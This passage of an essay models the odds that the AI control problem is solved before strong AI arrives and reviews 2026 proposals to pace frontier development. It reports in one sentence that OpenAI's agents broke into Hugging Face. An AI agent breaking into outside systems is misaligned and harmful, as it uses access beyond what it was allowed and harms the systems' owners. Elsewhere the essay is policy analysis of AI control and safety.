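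Work on capability has far more people and money than work on control, and its progress is easier to measure. Someone who expects the control problem to be solved first therefore has to argue that it is easy enough to overcome both disadvantages. LeCun can argue this because he thinks machines won't resist their makers unless someone builds them that way, but a person with no view on how machines will behave has no such reason.

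The first nuclear reactor gives some support to the optimists. The team that built it, led by the physicist Enrico Fermi, also built rods of cadmium, a metal that absorbs neutrons, to stop it. The reactor worked on the first try and stopped when Fermi ordered the rods back in. So inventors can have a method of control ready in time, even for something new and dangerous. Fermi's team could do this because they had measured neutrons in smaller piles of uranium and graphite. From those measurements they could calculate the size at which a reaction would sustain itself, whereas AI developers can't yet calculate when a model will become dangerous.

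Pessimists also need a reason for trusting human ingenuity on one problem and not the other. Yudkowsky and Soares reverse the optimists' position, trusting people to build a superintelligence but doubting that they can control one. Their reason is that control has to work on the first critical try. How far off strong AI is doesn't settle whether that reason is good enough.

### Two waiting times

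A simple model shows how much distance helps. Suppose strong AI arrives at random at a rate *a*, meaning that the average wait for it is 1/*a* years, and that a solution to the control problem arrives at a rate *c*. In any short period, the chance of each event is proportional to its rate. Whenever the first of them happens, the chance that it is the control solution is therefore *c*'s share of the total:

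chance that control comes first = *c* / (*a* + *c*)

If the average wait is 10 years for strong AI and 20 years for control, *a* is 0.1, *c* is 0.05, and the chance that control comes first is one third. The waits in the table are invented.

| Situation | Average wait for strong AI | Average wait for control | Chance that control comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 years | 20 years | 33% |
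| Strong AI is twice as far off | 20 years | 20 years | 50% |
| Strong AI is twice as far off, and control work slows equally | 20 years | 40 years | 33% |
| Ingenuity speeds up both | 5 years | 10 years | 33% |
| Control work alone doubles its pace | 10 years | 10 years | 50% |
| Strong AI is 300 years off | 300 years | 20 years | 94% |

If Ng was right that strong AI is hundreds of years away, the odds that control comes first are excellent, but only while people keep working on control. If they stop because strong AI is far off, *c* is zero, and so is the chance that control comes first, however long strong AI takes.

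The third row may be the realistic one. The number of people working full time on AI safety nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025, while expected dates for strong AI moved closer, which suggests that people work more on safety when they are more alarmed. Sarma and colleagues say that optimistic forecasts about AI attract money and talent, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment or make people complacent. They give the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular pace, which became a target that chip companies planned around. A widespread belief that strong AI is distant could likewise slow both AI development and safety work, leaving the odds of solving the control problem in time unchanged.

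The fourth row is a problem for the argument from ingenuity. If ingenuity speeds up work on control and capability equally, both will come sooner, but in the same order. Ingenuity is reassuring only if it speeds up control work more than capability work.

Waiting lowers the chance of solving the control problem in time, even when strong AI is quite far off. If strong AI is 50 years away on average and solving the control problem takes 20 years on average, people who start now have a 71% chance of finishing first. If they wait 20 years to begin, their chance falls to 48%, mainly because strong AI may arrive before they start. If they instead wait for a warning that is certain to come, five years' notice would give them a 22% chance of finishing in time, and they would need 46 years' notice for a 90% chance. These last two chances don't depend on how far off strong AI was before the warning.

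The model is too simple in two ways. It treats the two events as independent, but the same discovery can help with both, and AI systems are starting to do both kinds of research. It also keeps the rates constant, so strong AI, until it arrives, is equally likely to arrive in any given year, whereas most research builds up gradually. If each job took four steps in a row, with the same average total waits of 10 years for strong AI and 20 for control, the chance that control comes first would fall from 33% to 17%. Distance would also help more, because if the average wait for strong AI rose to 40 years, control would have an 83% chance of coming first in the four-step version, compared with 67% in the simple one.

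The most doubtful assumption is that a single "solution" arrives on one day. Researchers might solve the problem for systems slightly better than people and fail with much better ones, and a finished method does no good at a company that doesn't use it. The percentages are therefore no guide to the real odds, but in most realistic versions the odds should still depend on relative speed.

### How likely is likely enough

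People don't need to expect strong AI soon to prepare for it. Early in 1939, Szilard asked his fellow physicist Isidor Rabi to find out what Fermi thought of a uranium chain reaction. According to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, Fermi replied "Nuts!" and explained that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. Rabi objected that a 10% chance is not remote when people may die of it.

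The reasoning fits in a line. Preparing early is worthwhile if

*p* > cost of preparing / harm that preparing would prevent

where *p* is the chance that strong AI comes soon enough for early preparation to matter. If, to use invented numbers, preparing costs $10 billion and would prevent $1 trillion of harm, *p* only has to exceed 1%. Davidson's starting estimate of about 8% by 2036, which ignores how well AI works, is well above that. Someone who wants to do nothing has to be almost certain of premise 1, or think that preparation would achieve almost nothing.

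Sarma and colleagues set out this case and then warn that, if the possible harm is large enough, the formula seems to justify almost any spending. One answer is to apply the formula to each extra step instead of to preparation as a whole. If a second $10 billion would prevent only another $50 billion of harm, then *p* has to exceed 20% for that money to be well spent. Small efforts can therefore make sense even to people who doubt that strong AI is near, but expensive ones need better evidence.

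Some steps are useful whatever the date. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments build technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems, ways of tracking trends, and forums for international coordination. Strict safety requirements in the near term, by contrast, make sense mainly if strong AI is close. They also argue that different policies should respond to different evidence:

| Policy | When to act | Why |
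|---|---|---|
| Safety and security rules | When tests show that a model has a dangerous ability | The model could do harm before anyone sells it |
| Research, training and computing facilities | Now, and without interruption | They take years to build |
| Help for people who lose their jobs | When statistics show lost jobs or falling wages, using programs that governments set up beforehand | The effects are measurable, but new programs take years to create |

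They want governments to plan for the shorter of the plausible timelines, because building testing facilities that turn out to be unnecessary is a much smaller mistake than being surprised by a dangerous ability.

Both of their signals for rethinking a long timeline, software projects of several weeks and mostly automated AI research, look close. But they advise against using such signals as tripwires for a fixed response, because nobody can specify the right threshold or reaction far in advance. They would use them to structure regular reviews instead. Leaving the details open is sensible, but a signal is easy to explain away if nobody has committed to act on it. Committing to a public review within, say, 60 days of a signal would largely avoid both problems.

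### What early action costs

Preparing too early has drawbacks, and Sarma and colleagues list some that are easy to overlook because they are spread out and appear late. Complying with rules is easier for large companies than for start-ups. Barriers to open-source AI could leave power with a few laboratories. Badly designed limits could block tools that people need for defense, and nobody can count the inventions that researchers never attempted. Researchers can also waste their work, for example by spending ten years on safeguards for a kind of AI that nobody ends up building.

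Delaying AI itself could cost far more. In his 2022 essay, Russell imagined general AI giving everyone on Earth a standard of living that would be respectable in a rich country, which would raise world output from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year. Using a discount rate of 5%, he put the present value of the extra income at $13.5 quadrillion. On those figures, a one-year delay would cost about $640 trillion, more than eight times his starting figure for annual world output, and people who would have been cured that year would die.

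By the same figures, a year's delay reduces the value of the prize by just under 5%, so it is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of catastrophe enough to make up for that loss. If a catastrophe would destroy the whole prize, the delay must raise the chance of success by about five percentage points, say from 90% to 95%. If a catastrophe would also kill everyone alive, a smaller improvement would be enough.

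Russell also thinks it is a mistake to set AI's benefits against safety, because people won't enjoy the benefits if the risks come true. His example is nuclear power. From 1991 to 2010, the world added capacity at about a tenth of the yearly rate just before the 1986 Chernobyl accident. Critics of the nuclear industry might reply that fear caused some of that slowdown, and that overcautious regulation could slow AI in the same way without an accident.

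### Choosing to slow down

In 2026, people in the AI industry began to treat the timing of strong AI as something they could choose rather than only estimate. On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier." Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures a few days later, including those of Amodei, Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development."

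According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the signatories asked for tools to slow down if that ever became necessary, not for an immediate slowdown. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs' situation as one in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. A company that slows down alone loses customers and researchers to its rivals. If it could check that the others had slowed too, it would lose much less by pausing. Altman said after the break-in that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to strengthen its defenses.

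Some critics thought the statement too weak. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, strongly endorsed it but would have gone further. The statement's modest scope is also the best answer to the argument that strong AI is too far off to act on now. Even someone who expects strong AI in 2060 could support developing a brake now, since using it would be a separate decision.

Amodei called for a slowdown in September. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other major developers backed him and that policymakers' reactions were mixed. On November 30, Amodei outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would require leading AI companies to assess their risks, submit to testing and audits, and give outside evaluators the same access as employees. He also wants powers to control the overall pace, and a "speed limit" on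 using AI to build better AI.

The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help develop the next one. According to Michael Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026), Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version and postponed training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei still rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable." He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes people can build it safely.

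The proposal met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already responded to the September essay by asking why the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He agreed that competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company may gain from rules that preserve its lead, which is a good reason for someone else to write the rules but a weak argument against having them. A waiting period also seems less likely than most rules to favor the leader, because it would bind the company with the strongest new model.

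In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that the plan assumes careful work and moderate caution will be enough. If controlling a superintelligence needs a scientific advance nobody has made, a well-run company could follow every procedure and still fail. He also thinks Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate" and that its own race to superintelligence pushes others to race. He agrees with Amodei that states should be free to pass stricter laws, and that obeying a federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits for carelessness.

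Others worry that China would catch up. Parekh's second article on the proposal, *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026), says that Amodei and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, have disagreed about China and open-source AI all year. Amodei argues, and Mowshowitz agrees, that the United States can hold China back by restricting chip exports and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. The plan therefore depends on the restrictions working. The United States would also be asking China to cooperate on safety while trying to slow it down, although Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

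The two-waiting-times model gives a rough estimate of a speed limit's effect. Suppose a new generation of AI normally takes six months and each required wait adds its full length to that. A wait of 60 to 90 days would then make strong AI take a third to a half longer to arrive. If strong AI would otherwise take 10 years on average and control 20, the chance that control comes first would rise from 33% to between 40% and 43%. Anthropic's 14 days would raise it to 35%. The real effect would be smaller if companies kept developing at nearly full speed with their older models while they waited. There would be no effect if the law also kept new models out of alignment research and slowed that work by the same proportion.
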